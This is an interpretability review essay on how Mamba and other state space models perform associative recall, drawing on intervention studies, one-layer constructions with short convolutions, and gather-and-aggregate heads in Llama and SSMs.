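The theorem allows any position encoding and any computation at the query after the attention step, so adding an MLP doesn't get around it. But it assumes that numbers have limited precision, that the model must be right on every string, and that the query, key and value vectors at each position depend only on the token there. The last assumption lets Alice and Bob divide up the sum. With a short convolution in front of the attention, the key vector at a value token also depends on the key token before it, so the division no longer works. The convolution also helps in practice. When Okpekpe and Orvieto put one in front of one-layer attention, accuracy rose from 2% to 99%, and applying it to the key vectors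 alone was enough.

The bound describes how size must grow with length, and it doesn't by itself explain why attention of width 256 failed on 32 pairs. Thirty-two values from a vocabulary of at most 8,192 symbols hold at most 32 × 13 = 416 bits. A single head of width 256 could carry 4,096 bits even at 16 bits per number. A one-layer solution of this size may well exist, in which case training didn't find it.

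Hampe, Strobl and colleagues (2025), in *Concise One-Layer Transformers Can Perform Dictionary Lookup*, come closer to the conditions of AR by letting the vocabulary grow too. If a one-layer Transformer is to look up any key in any list of pairs from a vocabulary of N symbols, with each value in the position after its key, then

h × m × p ≥ (N log N) / 3

When the key and its value share one position, one layer with a single head of width four is enough, with a precision that grows with log N. Two layers of small fixed width can also handle a key and value in neighbouring positions, by first copying the key to the value's position and then using the one-layer solution.

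Their training experiments support this. With 100 pairs and 1,000 symbols, one-layer models of width 16 and 32 reached over 99% accuracy when key and value shared a position. When key and value were in neighbouring positions, no model of width up to 32 reached 1%. Even with only 10 pairs and 20 symbols, the best accuracy for neighbouring positions was about 22%. A single attention layer can easily look up a pair once something else has joined the key and value, but it can't easily join them itself in the same layer.

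None of this applies to Mamba, because both its convolution and its recurrence break the assumption about the vectors. When the state update is unrolled, the query's weight on position j includes the product of all the decay factors after j, which depend on the later tokens. A key's contribution therefore changes with the value that follows it, so Alice and Bob could not compute their parts separately. This gives the direct-retrieval view some theoretical support, since Mamba lacks the good reason that attention has to spread recall over two layers.

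### How a single layer could join key and value

The experiments establish that the successful two-layer Mamba models of Arora and colleagues do not store the key at the value's position between the layers, and that one layer is sufficient. But the intervention does not show how layer 0 gets from the input string to the 3 at the query.

Something in the layer has to connect C with 3. If the layer stored the two tokens separately, as plain linear attention does, the final C would only retrieve C. The first version of the paper credited Mamba's success to its short convolution, because Mamba did not learn AR without one. It did not establish what the convolution moved or where. In the later version, Arora and colleagues concede that they had not explained direct retrieval at this stage, and that "what is happening in that layer is unclear."

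The original claim is weak in one respect: its evidence doesn't establish "direct retrieval" as the mechanism. The evidence is only that the model stores no pair between the layers and doesn't need a second layer. Both would also be true of a layer that joins C and 3 in its convolution and looks up the pair in its state.

The best evidence that Mamba can manage without such a step comes from Okpekpe and Orvieto. They removed parts of the one-layer Mamba one at a time and retrained it. It still reached 98% without the convolution, and the same without the gate. The selective state update alone, placed in a Transformer-style layer with an MLP, also reached 98%. They conclude that Mamba's ability comes from the state update itself. This contradicts Arora and colleagues' finding that Mamba needs its convolution for AR, but the two experiments differ in several ways, including the number of queries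 and the tuning.

If the state update can combine the two tokens by itself, one way it could do so is through the decay factor. When the model reads the 3, it multiplies what C has just added to the state by a factor that depends on the 3, so the product depends on both tokens. But every later token multiplies that product again, and the state also holds 31 other pairs, so it is hard to see how the model would recover the 3 when it reads the final C. Okpekpe and Orvieto measured accuracy and did not intervene on the activations, so their ablations don't show whether a trained model does anything like this.

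## The case that Mamba performs induction through its short convolution

Arora and colleagues posted the third version of their paper on 30 January 2026, nearly eight months after the second. They state in the abstract that Mamba does implement induction after all, "not via the SSM, but instead via short convolutions". They changed their conclusion because of interventions inside Mamba's layer, which show how the layer connects C with 3 before the answer reaches the query.

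### Retraining with shorter convolutions

Arora and colleagues trained Mamba on AR with convolutions of width 4 (the default), 3, 2 and 1, and with no convolution at all. Performance was close to zero with width 1 or no convolution, but jumped at width 2.

A convolution of width 1 is a useful control because it keeps the component but only rescales each channel, without mixing in neighbouring tokens. Mamba fails at width 1, so it must need the convolution to bring in information from earlier tokens. Each value comes right after its key, so width 2 is the narrowest convolution that can combine the two.

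Based also depends on its short convolution, which normally covers three tokens. When Arora and colleagues replaced it with a long convolution like Hyena's, performance again fell to nearly zero. A long convolution could imitate a short one by giving no weight to anything beyond the last few tokens, so training probably didn't find this solution. A short window may help simply because it leaves fewer positions to choose from.

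A short convolution is not enough by itself, since Hyena has one that spans three tokens and still does badly. After joining C and 3, a model also has to find that pair again when it reads the final C. Based does this with linear attention, which matches vectors. Hyena relies on a long convolution whose weights depend on distance, which makes it harder to look something up by its content.

Okpekpe and Orvieto successfully trained a one-layer Mamba on AR without a short convolution, and Mamba can also learn ATR without one. Arora and colleagues' conclusion that Mamba needs short convolutions for AR is therefore too strong as a claim about the architecture. Their ablation shows that training found no other solution in this set-up. It doesn't show what the convolution does in a model that has one, which we can only learn by looking inside the layer.

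### Where the convolution carries the key

To access the vectors inside the Mamba block, Arora and colleagues loaded their trained weights into a simpler implementation of Mamba and checked that it performed the same. They then corrupted the key as before and restored the output of the short convolution at one position in one layer. This output, uₜ in the description of the block above, determines everything the layer writes into the state at that position.

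They did this for all their Mamba models, across widths and learning rates, and averaged the probability of the right answer over 64 inputs. Ten models had learnt the task well enough to be informative. In nine, restoring the layer 0 convolution at the next key, F in our example, recovered the right answer. The convolution's window at F covers 2, C, 3 and F, so it contains the whole pair.

In the tenth model, which has width 32 and was trained with a learning rate of 0.01, the answer came back at the value in layer 1. This fits the earlier result for the Mamba of width 32, which did all its recall in layer 1. That layer has its own convolution, which can carry C forward one position to the 3.

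The nine other models are more surprising because they could have joined the pair at the 3, as attention does. The window there covers A, 2, C and 3, but restoring the convolution's output at that position didn't bring the answer back. Arora and colleagues call the use of the next key unusual but don't explain it. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) reports a similar shift in Mamba trained on text, where convolutions in layer 39 move names one position forward.

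The intervention is strong evidence about the route the key takes. Everything in the context except the vector at F still comes from the corrupted string, in which no C precedes the 3. If the model answers 3 anyway, the link between C and 3 must pass through F.

The intervention is weaker evidence about the value because the 3 is the same in both runs, so it doesn't show how the 3 moves. Arora and colleagues say that the convolution moves both the key and the value to the next key. This is a reasonable inference, since the layer could hardly store 3 under C at that position if the 3 were missing there. Corrupting the 3 instead of the C would test it directly.

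The result also explains why their earlier test pointed to direct retrieval, because layer 0 joins the pair and retrieves it before layer 1 begins. Arora and colleagues consider these two steps induction, wherever the joining takes place. The result doesn't settle whether a mechanism inside one layer should be called induction.

### A single layer at work on the example

The simplest construction in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* shows most clearly how one layer can do both steps. It uses a simplified Mamba with no gate, nonlinear functions or decay, so every a equals 1 and the state only accumulates.

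Each token is a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary, in which the token's own entry is 1 and the rest are 0. The dot product of two one-hot vectors is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 if they differ. We can then picture the state as a table with one row and one column for every token. To store 3 under C, the layer adds 1 to the cell in row C and column 3. To read with C, it returns all of row C.

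Without a convolution, what the layer writes at each position depends only on the token there. If the layer uses each token as its own key, querying with C returns only C, as in plain linear attention.

Other weights don't help. With no decay, the state is a sum of one contribution per token, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Compare these two lists:

A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1

A 2 C 9 F 3 D 1

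The two sequences contain the same tokens, so they leave the same state, but C goes with 3 in the first and with 9 in the second. No way of reading the state could get both right. This proof doesn't apply to a full Mamba, because its decay makes order matter.

The next step adds a convolution of width 2. Mamba's convolution is depthwise: as Raschka explains, each channel reads only its own earlier values. The construction therefore starts by copying the token's vector into two sets of channels. The convolution then gives one set the previous token's values and leaves the other unchanged. At the position of the 3, one set holds C and the other holds 3.

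The layer takes its write vector from the shifted set and its read vector from the unshifted set:

bₜ = xₜ₋₁

cₜ = xₜ

What it stores for later output is the current token xₜ. The layer therefore stores every token under the token before it:

| Position | Current token | Entry added to the state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none, as no token comes before it |
| 2 | 2 | 2 under A |
| 3 | C | C under 2 |
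| 4 | 3 | 3 under C |
| 5 | F | F under 3 |
| 6 | 9 | 9 under F |
| 7 | D | D under 9 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 under D |
| 9 | C (query) | C under 1 |

When the layer reads with the final C, its output is

yₜ = Σⱼ (xⱼ₋₁ · xₜ) xⱼ

The dot product is 1 only at position 4, where the previous token was C, so the sum is 3.

Half of these entries are accidental. The layer does not detect where one pair ends and the next begins, so it also stores C under 2, F under 3, D under 9 and C under 1. These entries don't affect the answer because they are all in the rows of values, and the query is always a key. This requires keys and values to come from separate vocabularies, as they do in the tests of Arora and colleagues and of *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*. If the same token could be both a key and a value in one string, the accidental entries would compete with the right answer. In A 2 C 3 F C D 1 C, row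 C contains both 3 and D, and the layer returns the two with equal strength.

The construction joins each pair at its value, but a small change makes it match the nine Mamba models. With a convolution of at least three tokens, the layer can store the previous token under the one before that:

bₜ = xₜ₋₂

The read vector is unchanged, but at F the layer now stores 3 under C. It stores the same pairs as before, each one step later, and stores the last pair, D 1, just as the model reads the final C. (The strings of Arora and colleagues have a divider token before the query, so the layer stores the last pair at the divider.) The delay loses no pairs, which makes it less puzzling that trained models store them this way, though it doesn't explain why they do so rather than store each pair immediately.

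### Finding the pairs in a trained state

One-hot vectors make the arithmetic easy, but they require a huge state. For a vocabulary of 8,192 symbols, the table would have about 67 million cells. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* therefore gives a second construction with much shorter vectors that are nearly at right angles. Reading with C then returns 3 plus a small amount of every other stored token. As long as these errors stay small, 3 is still the strongest candidate.

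Comparing a trained model's weights directly with the construction would be a misleading way to test whether training produces something similar, because many different sets of weights carry out the same computation. For example, rotating all the token vectors and undoing the rotation in the next matrix changes the weights but not the output.

The researchers instead converted the state into a table in which each cell shows how strongly the model would predict one token if it read the state with another. To do this, they multiplied the state on one side by the matrices that turn a token into a read vector, and on the other by the matrices that turn a stored vector into a predicted token. The trained model's raw state had no visible pattern, but the converted table closely matched the key-value pairs in the context.

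This is the clearest evidence that a state can hold joined pairs, because we can see what the layer has stored, whereas an intervention shows only that the answer depends on a vector. But the conversion works neatly because the model is linear throughout. A full Mamba passes its input through SiLU, fades old entries and gates the result, so the match is weaker evidence of how the Mamba models of Arora and colleagues work.

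### The puzzle of the two-token convolution

Arora and colleagues' account does not explain how Mamba learns AR with a convolution of width 2, the smallest width at which it does so. In nine of their ten working models, the convolution brings the key to the next key's position, which requires a window of at least three tokens. At width 2, the window at the next key, F, covers only F and the value 3, so it does not reach the key C. The width-2 models must therefore join C and 3 somewhere else.

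The obvious place to look is the position of the 3, where a two-token window covers the whole pair. For the different widths, however, Arora and colleagues report only the effect of restoring the input of layer 1, and restoring the value there helped none of the models. They conclude that direct retrieval persists at every width.

This rules out the Transformer's arrangement, in which layer 0 stores the pair at the 3 for layer 1 to use. Layer 0 could still join the pair at the 3 and finish using it there before layer 1 begins. Testing this would require restoring the convolution's output at the value in a width-2 model, which Arora and colleagues don't report doing.

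The linear model from the previous subsection makes it more likely that Mamba joins C and 3 at the value. Its convolution also has width 2, and its converted state contains the right pairs. It has no decay that could link neighbouring tokens instead, so it can join C and 3 only in the window at the 3. A full Mamba could join them in other ways, but this is the simplest.

If width-2 Mamba models do join the pair at the value, the position where the pair is joined depends on the width of the convolution and possibly on chance in training. The more general claim would be that the convolution joins the pair and the state stores it. The evidence for this claim is good for the nine models with the default width and indirect for width 2.

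### Regression, Markov chains and Canon layers

Other researchers have arrived at the same role for the short convolution without studying these models. Wang, Shi and Fox (2025) describe sequence layers with a memory as solving a regression problem while they read, an idea they call test-time regression. The state is a matrix M, and the layer tries to choose it so that multiplying M by each earlier key vector gives the matching value vector:

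minimise Σⱼ ‖vⱼ − M kⱼ‖²

In ordinary linear attention, kⱼ and vⱼ come from the same token. With one-hot vectors, the layer would learn to map A to A, 2 to 2 and C to C. This solves the regression problem perfectly but is useless for recall, because it doesn't record which tokens appeared together. *Flipping the Script*, a post by mlechner, a developer of the LFM2 language models, likewise argues that taking both vectors from one input limits what the layer can learn, and that a convolution of width 2 or more, applied at least to the key vectors, removes the limit. If kⱼ comes from the previous token, one of the regression examples pairs the key C with the value 3, and the best M maps C to 3.

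This account explains why so many designs include short convolutions. Linear attention and DeltaNet update their states differently, but on this view both approach the same minimum, and neither can recover a pair that was never among its examples. The argument is about what a layer could learn, so it supports the mechanism but doesn't show that any particular model uses it.

Work on Markov chains gives experimental support. In the simplest Markov chains, the probabilities of the next token depend only on the current one. *From Markov to Laplace* examines how Mamba learns these probabilities from the string it is reading. To predict what follows C, the model should count how often each token has followed C so far. The one-layer construction does this by adding 1 to the cell for a pair of tokens each time the second follows the first. AR is the special case in which each key has appeared only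 once, so its row has a single entry.

A one-layer Mamba solves the Markov task. *From Markov to Laplace* reports that without the convolution, a single layer can't learn the best estimate at any width, and Mamba needs two layers. A one-layer Transformer normally fails too, but succeeds with a convolution on its query, key and value vectors, so the convolution makes a second layer unnecessary in both architectures. This agrees with Okpekpe and Orvieto's result for one-layer attention on multi-query AR. The idea goes back to the smeared key of Olsson and colleagues.

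Two layers of Mamba without a convolution were enough for the Markov task, but the two-layer Mamba of Arora and colleagues stayed near zero on AR. A two-layer Mamba can evidently relate neighbouring tokens without a convolution, so its failure on AR may be a failure of training, perhaps because AR with thousands of symbols is harder to learn without one.

Arora and colleagues also cite Canon layers, a short convolution component that Allen-Zhu and Alfarano (2025) added to various architectures. The rationale is that many kinds of model can use a way of mixing neighbouring tokens that takes little compute, whatever they use for longer distances. Canon layers are weaker support than the Markov experiments, because local mixing could help for many reasons other than recall.

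### Newer designs with a narrower convolution or none

*2Mamba2Furious* (2026) reports the same jump at width 2 in its attempt to simplify Mamba-2. It starts from plain linear attention and adds parts of Mamba-2 one at a time. A convolution over two tokens made a significant difference, while adding a third token or a SiLU after the convolution helped only slightly. The final design uses a convolution of width 2 without SiLU, partly because each additional token takes more memory.

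Dropping the convolution altogether can cost surprisingly little. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) compares Gated DeltaNet, a version of DeltaNet with a decay, with and without its short convolution. The measure is the loss on ordinary web text, where lower is better:

| | Early in training | After ten times as much training |
|---|---|---|
| With short convolution | 4.336 | 3.929 |
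| Without short convolution | 4.368 | 3.942 |

The convolution helped throughout, but the gap shrank from 0.032 to 0.013. This is compatible with Mamba's failure on AR without its convolution. Most words in ordinary text don't require the model to recall a particular pair, so even a large change in recall could have little effect on the average. A language model also has many layers, and an earlier one can join the pair if the convolution is missing.

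LFM2 takes the opposite approach. According to mlechner, it keeps short convolutions, drops linear attention, and uses ordinary attention for long distances. This split is close to the one in Based.

Mamba-3 is the most interesting case, because its designs for the state update and the convolution are connected. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, report that two changes can together replace the short convolution, which researchers had thought essential for recurrent language models. One is a new state update:

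hₜ = αₜ hₜ₋₁ + βₜ Bₜ₋₁ xₜ₋₁ + γₜ Bₜ xₜ

The factors αₜ, βₜ and γₜ depend on the current token. The new middle term adds the previous token's contribution again, so the update contains a convolution over two tokens. The other change adds learned constants, or biases, to the write vector B and the read vector C.

This doesn't seem to hurt Mamba-3's language modelling. At 1.5 billion parameters, its basic version scores 0.6 percentage points higher on average than Gated DeltaNet, the next best model in the comparison. Lahoti and colleagues also report significant gains on retrieval. But these gains come from the whole design, which includes other changes to the state, so we can't use them to judge how well the new update replaces the convolution in recall.

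The equation suggests that Mamba-3's recurrence can't replace the short convolution in the same way. When Mamba-3 reads the 3 in our example, again with one-hot vectors, the middle term stores C under C and the last term stores 3 under 3. Each term multiplies a write vector and an input from the same token, so neither stores 3 under C.

Mamba first blends neighbouring tokens and then computes the write vector from the blend. If we ignore SiLU and write the blend of tokens C and 3 as C + 3, storing it under itself gives four entries: C under C, 3 under C, C under 3, and 3 under 3. Recall needs 3 under C. Mamba-3 applies its convolution after the multiplication, so the convolution cannot produce that entry.

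Mamba-3 could still recall with two layers by using its biases. The biases are the same for every token, so they give each position some weight on recent positions regardless of which tokens are there. With a fast decay, most of that weight falls on the current token and the one before it. A first layer could therefore bring C to the position of the 3, much like a previous-token head in a Transformer, and the next layer could store 3 under C and look it up.

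This is an inference from the equations, and the factors that depend on the current token may allow other solutions. Two experiments would test whether Mamba-3 relies on an earlier layer to join the pair. If it does, a one-layer version without a short convolution should do badly on AR, and restoring the value position between the layers of a two-layer version should recover the answer.

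## The case that models trained on text share one two-step mechanism

The Mamba models of Arora and colleagues learned only AR. A language model learns recall alongside everything else that helps predict text, and it usually has many more layers. Several groups have looked inside SSMs trained on text and concluded that they retrieve information much as Transformers do. On this view, one component joins related pieces of information at some position in the context, and another later picks out the joined piece the model needs. The evidence comes from Mamba models with 130 and 370 million parameters and from SSMs with seven or eight billion.

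### Similar features in Mamba and a Transformer

Wang and colleagues compared the 130-million-parameter Mamba with Pythia-160M, a Transformer. Both models were trained on the same text with the same tokenizer, so most of the differences between them should come from the architecture.

Wang and colleagues compared Pythia and Mamba using sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a residual stream vector down into features, each ideally representing something recognisable, such as digits or website addresses. For every feature in Pythia, they found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated with it most closely over a million tokens. These best correlations averaged 0.74. The average was 0.76 when they searched a second Pythia trained from a different random seed, so changing the architecture made little more difference than repeating the training.

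This result is only limited evidence about recall. The closest matches are mostly features that respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark, and any model of text has to recognise those. Mamba's 24 layers also provided twice as many candidate features as Pythia's 12, which improves the chance of a close match. Finally, two models can represent the same things but move information between positions in different ways.

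### The induction circuit in Mamba-130M

Wang and colleagues used path patching, a relative of the interchange intervention, to see how Mamba moves the information. It works in the opposite direction from the restorations described earlier. The experimenter runs the model on the original string, inserts one activation from a corrupted run, and measures how much the right answer's score falls. Activations on other paths keep their original values, so only the chosen path carries the change.

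The strings consisted of random tokens, with one token returning at the end after a distance of 8 to 128 tokens. In our example, A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C, the returning token is C and the right answer is 3. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the answer:

1. They corrupted the 3 and replaced the state of one layer at a time, just before the final C. In layer 17, this lowered the logit of 3 (the raw score that the model converts into a probability) by 8 to 10. In layer 20 it fell by 2 at most, and most other layers had almost no effect.
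2. They replaced the output of layer 17's convolution at one position at a time. At F, the logit fell by 9 to 17. At the other positions they tested, it changed by about 0.5 at most.
3. They replaced the input of that convolution. With the 3 corrupted, replacing the input at the position of the 3 lowered the logit by 9 to 15. With the C corrupted, replacing the input at the position of the C lowered it by 8 to 11.

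These are large effects. If the other logits stay the same, a drop of 9 in the right answer's logit divides its odds by about 8,000.

The convolution in layer 17 therefore brings C and 3 together at F, the layer writes them into its state there, and the final C retrieves the 3. Nine of the ten small models of Arora and colleagues have the same arrangement, though the movement of the value was only inferred there. Wang and colleagues corrupted both tokens and found, in their third step, that both reach F through the convolution.

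A further measurement shows that layer 17 joins the pair as well as looking it up. When Wang and colleagues corrupted C and replaced the convolution's input at the position of the 3, the logit changed by at most 1.5. In the usual Transformer circuit, an earlier layer would already have copied C to that position, so replacing the vector there would have removed most of the answer. Mamba-130M seems to do little of this copying in the 17 layers before layer 17.

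Wang and colleagues conclude that Mamba and Transformers implement the same induction algorithm. Mamba's convolution corresponds to the previous-token head and its state to the induction head. This fairly describes what the components do, although the Transformer needs two layers and Mamba only one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is qualitative, because they have no measure of how similar two circuits are.

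The circuit may also be incomplete over longer distances. At 64 and 128 tokens, replacing layer 12's state lowered the logit by about 2, more than replacing layer 20's state did. Wang and colleagues describe the layers other than 17 and 20 as mostly irrelevant and don't discuss layer 12.

### The off-by-one pattern

Mamba-130M writes the 3 into its state one token late, at F. Wang and colleagues call this the off-by-one pattern and found nothing like it in Transformers.

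They also found it on another task, where the model must choose between two names mentioned earlier in a sentence. They replaced the convolution's output at each layer and position and measured how much the preference for one name over the other changed. Only positions immediately after a name mattered. After "Brandon and Mark went", for example, information about Brandon would enter the state at "and", and information about Mark at "went".

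Nobody has explained why this happens. It is probably not an accident of one training run, since it appears in language models of two sizes and in the small AR models, which were not trained on text. These models all use Mamba's architecture, so the cause may lie there or in how such models usually train.

### Naming the indirect object in Mamba-370M

The model of the second size is mamba-370m, which has 370 million parameters and 48 layers. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso studied how it completes sentences like this one:

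Then, Anna, Ben and Clara went to the park. Clara and Anna gave a book to

The answer is Ben, the only name the second sentence has not repeated. Researchers call this task indirect object identification. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso chose mamba-370m because it is the smallest Mamba that does the task well, with about 96% accuracy.

Layer 39 is the bottleneck. Replacing the input of each layer at each position with its value from a corrupted prompt had the largest effects at layers 0 and 39. Deleting either layer also ruined the answer, although about half of the model's layers could be removed with little loss.

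A more specific experiment tested which layers move information between positions. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso first corrupted the input to every layer's convolution, so that no layer could move the names that matter. They then restored layers one at a time, each time choosing the one that improved accuracy most, until the model was right about 90% of the time. They always restored layer 39 first. Layers 15 and 39 were in every final set of restored layers, while layer 0 was missing from 82% of the sets. Evidently, layer 0 processes the names at their own positions, and layer 39 moves them to the end of the prompt.

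The convolution in layer 39 first shifts each name one position forward. An earlier layer could have done this shifting, so Ensign and Garriga-Alonso intervened separately on the part of the convolution that reads the current token and on the parts that read earlier ones. At the position after a name, the part that reads the previous token made the difference. (The convolution nominally covers four tokens, but its weight on the oldest is always zero in this model, probably because of a bug in the training code.)

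They could also replace one name with another inside the model. For each name, they averaged the vectors that enter layer 39's state update one position after the name. Subtracting one name's average and adding another's changed the model's answer accordingly more than 95% of the time. This is strong evidence that the names enter the state there, because editing that single position is enough to control the output.

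The averages for the first three names in the prompt were interchangeable but much less compatible with those for the fourth and fifth. So when a name reaches layer 39, its vector already reflects whether it is a first or a second mention. The convolution can't always distinguish the two, because the third and fifth names both follow "and" and its window is too short to cover the rest of the prompt. Some earlier layer must have carried information between the two sentences.

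The model has to find the name that did not recur. The prompt has no query that matches a stored key, so this circuit is not simple associative recall. The study still shows that a Mamba trained on text can divide retrieval between layers, with an earlier layer preparing what layer 39 reads. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso leave open what happens before layer 39, including the role of layer 15, and how later layers turn layer 39's output into a name.

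### Gather-and-aggregate on a multiple-choice question

The claim of a shared mechanism in large models comes from Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*. Much of their evidence comes from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. One question asks for the central node of a wireless network and offers these options:

A. WPA
B. Access Point
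C. WAP
D. Access Port

The model has to answer with a letter. Knowing that the answer is an access point isn't enough, because it must also retrieve the letter that stands next to those words. Bick and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B, a Transformer with 32 layers, does this in two stages:

1. In layer 16, a gather head collects the tokens of each option at the line break that ends it. The line break after "Access Point" now holds a summary of the whole option, including the letter B.
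2. In layer 17, an aggregate head attends from the end of the prompt to the four line breaks. It gives the most weight to the one that ends the correct option and brings the summary to the final position, where the model outputs B.

Bick and colleagues call this mechanism gather-and-aggregate. They acknowledge that earlier work on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter Transformer, described similar heads for multiple-choice questions. But they claim that the mechanism serves retrieval more generally and that SSMs have it too.

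Gather-and-aggregate resembles induction in that the model joins an option's letter and text at one position before looking them up. Unlike in induction, the query doesn't have to repeat an earlier token. The pieces can also be further apart, since an option can easily be longer than the four tokens that Mamba's convolution covers. An SSM would then have to use its state to gather the option. If it also uses a state to look up the summary, it needs a second layer, which the induction circuit in Mamba-130M does not.

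### Removing single heads from Llama

To find the two heads, Bick and colleagues removed layers from the end of Llama one at a time. Scores on knowledge tests fell steadily, but the MMLU score hardly changed until they removed layer 17, when it collapsed. They then kept the first 18 layers and, in the last two of these, switched off all but one head per layer.

This heavily pruned model still scored 66.3% on MMLU. Removing the gather head lowered the score to 24.4%, and removing the aggregate head lowered it to 25.6%, both close to the 25% expected from guessing. The model's average on the knowledge tests stayed at about 39% in all three cases. It needs both heads to score well above chance on MMLU, as one would expect if the aggregate head reads what the gather head has written.

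The dependence on single heads is partly a result of the pruning. Bick and colleagues tested the unpruned Llama on a dictionary task, a version of AR with ordinary words, in which the prompt lists entries such as "scallops:84" and then asks for the value of "scallops". With 20 entries, the model was right 85.6% of the time. Removing the gather head lowered this to 76%, and removing the aggregate head lowered it to 62%. Both heads therefore matter for AR too, but the unpruned model has other ways to find the answer.

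### The same removals in two state space models

Bick and colleagues repeated the pruning on two SSMs. Llamba-8B uses Mamba-2 layers, which have heads much like a Transformer's. Falcon-Mamba-7B uses the original Mamba, so the researchers treated each of the 8,192 channels in a layer as a small head. They kept one gather head and two aggregate heads in Llamba, and four channels of each kind in Falcon-Mamba. The table gives MMLU scores in per cent.

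| Kept in the last two layers | Llama-3.1-8B | Llamba-8B | Falcon-Mamba-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather and aggregate heads | 66.3 | 58.9 | 52.3 |
| Aggregate heads only | 24.4 | 42.2 | 35.9 |
| Gather heads only | 25.6 | 38.0 | 39.4 |
| Neither | 25.6 | 29.8 | 25.0 |

Eight channels can raise Falcon-Mamba from chance to 52.3%. Scores on the knowledge tests barely changed, except for a small fall in Llamba when both kinds of head were missing. In both SSMs, as in Llama, a very small part of the model determines whether it scores above chance.

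Bick and colleagues' claim that removing either kind of head reduces accuracy to nearly random levels holds for Llama but not for the SSMs, which still score between 36% and 42% with only one kind. In Falcon-Mamba, keeping only the aggregate channels raises the score by about 11 percentage points over keeping neither kind, and keeping only the gather channels raises it by about 14. Keeping both raises it by 27, only slightly more than the sum. If the aggregate channels could only read what these four gather channels had written, they would add nothing by themselves.

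The aggregate channels might work alone because earlier layers, which Bick and colleagues left intact, have already gathered some of the options. The 14 points from the gather channels are harder to explain this way. With the aggregate channels gone, nothing else in the last layer can bring an answer to the end of the prompt, so the gather channels seem to do part of the retrieval directly, in addition to any gathering. The removals therefore show that a few channels are crucial in Falcon-Mamba, but they don't show the clean division into two stages seen in Llama.

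A second experiment is better evidence for the two stages. Bick and colleagues restricted the remaining heads so that gather heads could only move information within an option to its final token, and aggregate heads could only read those final tokens. This prevented gather heads from sending information directly to the end of the prompt. Bick and colleagues report that all three models still matched the accuracy of their unmodified counterparts, though this can only be roughly true of Falcon-Mamba, since by their own count its pruned version reaches 86% of its full score. The result still suggests that the two-stage route is enough for most of the performance, even if the unrestricted models also use other routes.

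### Whether Llamba inherited the mechanism

Llamba is weaker evidence than Falcon-Mamba because its developers trained it to imitate Llama-3.1-8B, a method called distillation. In part of this training, each of Llamba's Mamba-2 layers receives the output of Llama's previous layer and learns to produce the output of Llama's corresponding layer.

If layer 16 of the teacher places a summary of each option at its line break, layer 16 of the student has to learn to place something similar there. Llamba's gather and aggregate heads are in layers 16 and 17, the same layers as in Llama. This shows that an SSM can carry out gather-and-aggregate, but not that it would learn the mechanism without a teacher.

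Falcon-Mamba learned from text without imitating a Transformer. Its critical channels are in layers 35 and 36 of 64, just past the middle of the network, as in Llama. The case for convergence among large models therefore depends largely on Falcon-Mamba, but the removals give the least support for separate stages in that model. Its removals were also tested on MMLU rather than AR. Bick and colleagues tested individual heads on the dictionary task in Llama, Llamba and a hybrid, but not in Falcon-Mamba.

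The Mamba models with 130 and 370 million parameters had no Transformer teacher either. They add to the evidence that SSMs can learn to join information before looking it up, but neither study tested for gather-and-aggregate.

Bick and colleagues' results contradict the early claim by Arora and colleagues that SSMs retrieve directly. Bick and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the difference between small models trained on synthetic tasks and language models tested on natural benchmarks.

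### Smoother patterns and weaker heads

Bick and colleagues argue that SSMs are worse at retrieval than Transformers because they carry out the same two stages less precisely. They compared the attention-like matrices of the critical heads. In Llama, the aggregate head concentrates its weight on the line breaks. In Llamba and Falcon-Mamba, the weight spreads to neighbouring tokens, and gather heads also pick up tokens from outside the option they should summarise.

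A blurred head brings some of the wrong information along, so an SSM needs more heads for the same job. With one aggregate head, the pruned Llama keeps 98% of its MMLU score. Llamba needs two heads to keep 95%, and Falcon-Mamba's four channels keep 86%. (A channel of the original Mamba is much smaller than a Transformer head, so the comparison with Falcon-Mamba isn't quite fair.)

Removing heads from complete models gives a similar picture. Bick and colleagues ranked the heads by their importance on the dictionary task and removed the top ones:

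| Heads removed | Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | Llamba-8B, MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.1% | 60.7% |
| 10 | 61.9% | 59.6% |
| 20 | 38.1% | 59.0% |
| 30 | 38.7% | 58.1% |

They interpret Llamba's slow decline as redundancy, with many weak heads sharing the work. That is plausible, but it fits poorly with their claim that retrieval in SSMs also depends on a few heads. The few heads are critical in the pruned Llamba because pruning has removed the alternatives. In the complete model, removing 30 top-ranked heads lowers the score by fewer than three points. The same results would appear if the ranking had missed the heads that matter most for MMLU.

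Bick and colleagues also point out that pruning layers from the end is a poor way to find the two stages when other layers lie between them, as they sometimes do. For such cases they suggest activation patching, the kind of intervention that Wang and colleagues used on the much smaller Mamba.

### Serial recall in seven models

Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, compared the behaviour of four Transformers (Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma) with that of three recurrent models: Mamba-130M, Falcon3-Mamba-7B and RecurrentGemma-9B. They used random tokens so that the meaning of the text could not help. In each prompt, one token A recurs several times, each time with different tokens after it, and the prompt ends with another A:

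A … A … A … A

On average over thousands of prompts, all seven models gave a raised probability to the tokens that had directly followed an earlier A. Bajaj and colleagues call this serial recall. An induction head produces the same behaviour, except that here several continuations compete. Mistral favoured continuations near the end of the prompt and Falcon3-Mamba favoured those near the beginning, but Transformers and recurrent models did not differ consistently.

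In a harder test, each A also had a distinctive token before it. The prompt contained five such triples, separated by 200 random tokens, and ended with the first two tokens of one of them. To complete the right triple, a model has to use both A and the token before it. The four Transformers and RecurrentGemma mostly gave the right token the highest probability. Mamba and Falcon3-Mamba did so less reliably, especially when the triple was the last of the five.

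Bajaj and colleagues also removed the heads with the strongest induction pattern from the Transformers. In 13 of 16 comparisons, serial recall fell by more than it did after removing the same number of random heads.

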